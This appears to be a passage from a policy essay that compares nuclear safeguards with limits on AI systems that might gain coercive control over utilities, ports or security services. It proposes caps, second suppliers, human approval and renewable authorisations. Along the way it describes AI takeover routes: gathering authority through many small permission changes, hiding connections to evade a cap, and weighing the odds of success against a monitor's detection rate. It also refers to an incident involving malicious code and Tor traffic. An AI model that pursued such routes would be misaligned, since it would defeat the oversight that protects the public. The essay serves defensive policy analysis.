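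Measurement errors may also hide small diversions. Cochran describes a pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about 1% of which is plutonium. The plant's accounts are typically off by 0.5–1%, so 4–8 kilograms could go missing unnoticed, and the IAEA considers 8 kilograms enough for a bomb. A plant ten times larger could lose that much in about a month. Similarly, an AI-run firm could gain authority over a utility's network through many small changes to its permissions, each too minor to report. Reviewers should compare its permissions with those of two or three years ago, as well as with last month's.

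The criticism is strongest for a country that has prepared everything else in advance. If a country still has to build a secret plant, inspectors may find the plant first.

Inspections can also deter a country that they might not stop, and the same applies to an AI system that cares about failing. In the earlier example, the most dangerous holding gave a 0.39 chance of success, and an agent with a poor lawful alternative needed more than 0.15 for an attempt to be worthwhile. If the watch had a chance d of stopping the attempt in time, the agent's chance of success would fall to 0.39 × (1 − d), which is below 0.15 when d is greater than about 0.62. A watch that failed a third of the time could therefore still make the attempt unattractive, provided the agent believed that it worked that well.

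### Limits that work without a warning

Cochran would have countries without nuclear weapons give up bomb-sized amounts of separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and the plants that make them, rather than simply have inspectors work faster. Such a ban would work even if nobody could tell what a country intended. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and countries that want these plants for their power stations would have to give up something lawful.

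A government could set similar limits on AI systems by capping the combined holdings of any one system, requiring important customers to keep a second supplier, or requiring a person to approve certain actions. AISI applied the same principle to its own tests after the July incident, saying that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected (AISI, 2026).

The July incident is evidence for requiring human approval. The software project's maintainer had received no alarm, but refused the malicious code because reviewing contributions was part of the job. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on someone being vigilant. Human approval works best for rare and serious actions, such as disconnecting a whole utility or sending armed drones into a city. It works badly for thousands of routine decisions a day, and can be dangerous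 when action is urgent. A firm that had to wake someone before isolating each infected machine would lose many machines to the attacker.

A second supplier protects best against denial. In the earlier example, whoever ran the port could cause a week of hunger in a city with food for 3 days. If another port could take over within 5 days, the hunger would last only 2 days. The city wouldn't have to detect a plot or prove anything about the AI system. But a second supplier is little help against command, because a spare security contractor doesn't stop armed robots that are already inside the ministry.

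A cap on combined holdings is useful when each holding is fairly harmless alone. In the previous section's example, the monitoring firm and the logistics company exceeded the alarm level only if the same AI system ran both. A cap at that level would have blocked the combination before anyone had to decide whether it was suspicious. Officials would still need a register to enforce the cap, and a system that hid its connections could evade the cap. They might also set the cap at the wrong level, since the weights are so uncertain.

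Limits are better than warnings when a holding can be turned into coercive control within minutes or hours, the harm would be hard to reverse, and few firms have such a holding. Suppose keeping a second supplier ready costs $1 million a year. Doing this for 200 services that could stop electricity or water within a day would cost $200 million a year, while doing it for all 10,000 firms on the watch list would cost $10 billion, most of it spent protecting against firms that could never threaten anyone.

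Warnings are better than limits when conversion takes months and a limit would burden many honest owners. The clearest case is money, because a cap on every large fund would be expensive and easy to evade, while a freeze takes only days once somebody notices that a fund has started buying security firms. Warnings can also reveal dangers that the rules' writers didn't foresee, as unexpected Tor traffic did at AISI.

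Some measures combine the two. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the model's most worrying behaviour appeared only after a 24-hour review, when Anthropic's staff were already using it under monitoring. It recommends deploying models in stages, with live monitoring and authorisations that must be renewed. If a firm's permission to disconnect machines expires every six months, uneasy officials can let it lapse without proving that the firm is plotting.

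A limit can also give officials time to act on a warning. Suppose the monitoring firm serves ten utilities, and a rule built into the utilities' own equipment allows the firm's software to shut down only one of them a day. The first shutdown raises the alarm. If officials need one day to confirm it and three days to remove the software, four utilities lose service instead of ten. The same rule would slow the firm's response if real attackers hit several utilities at once, so a duty officer at each utility should be able to lift it.
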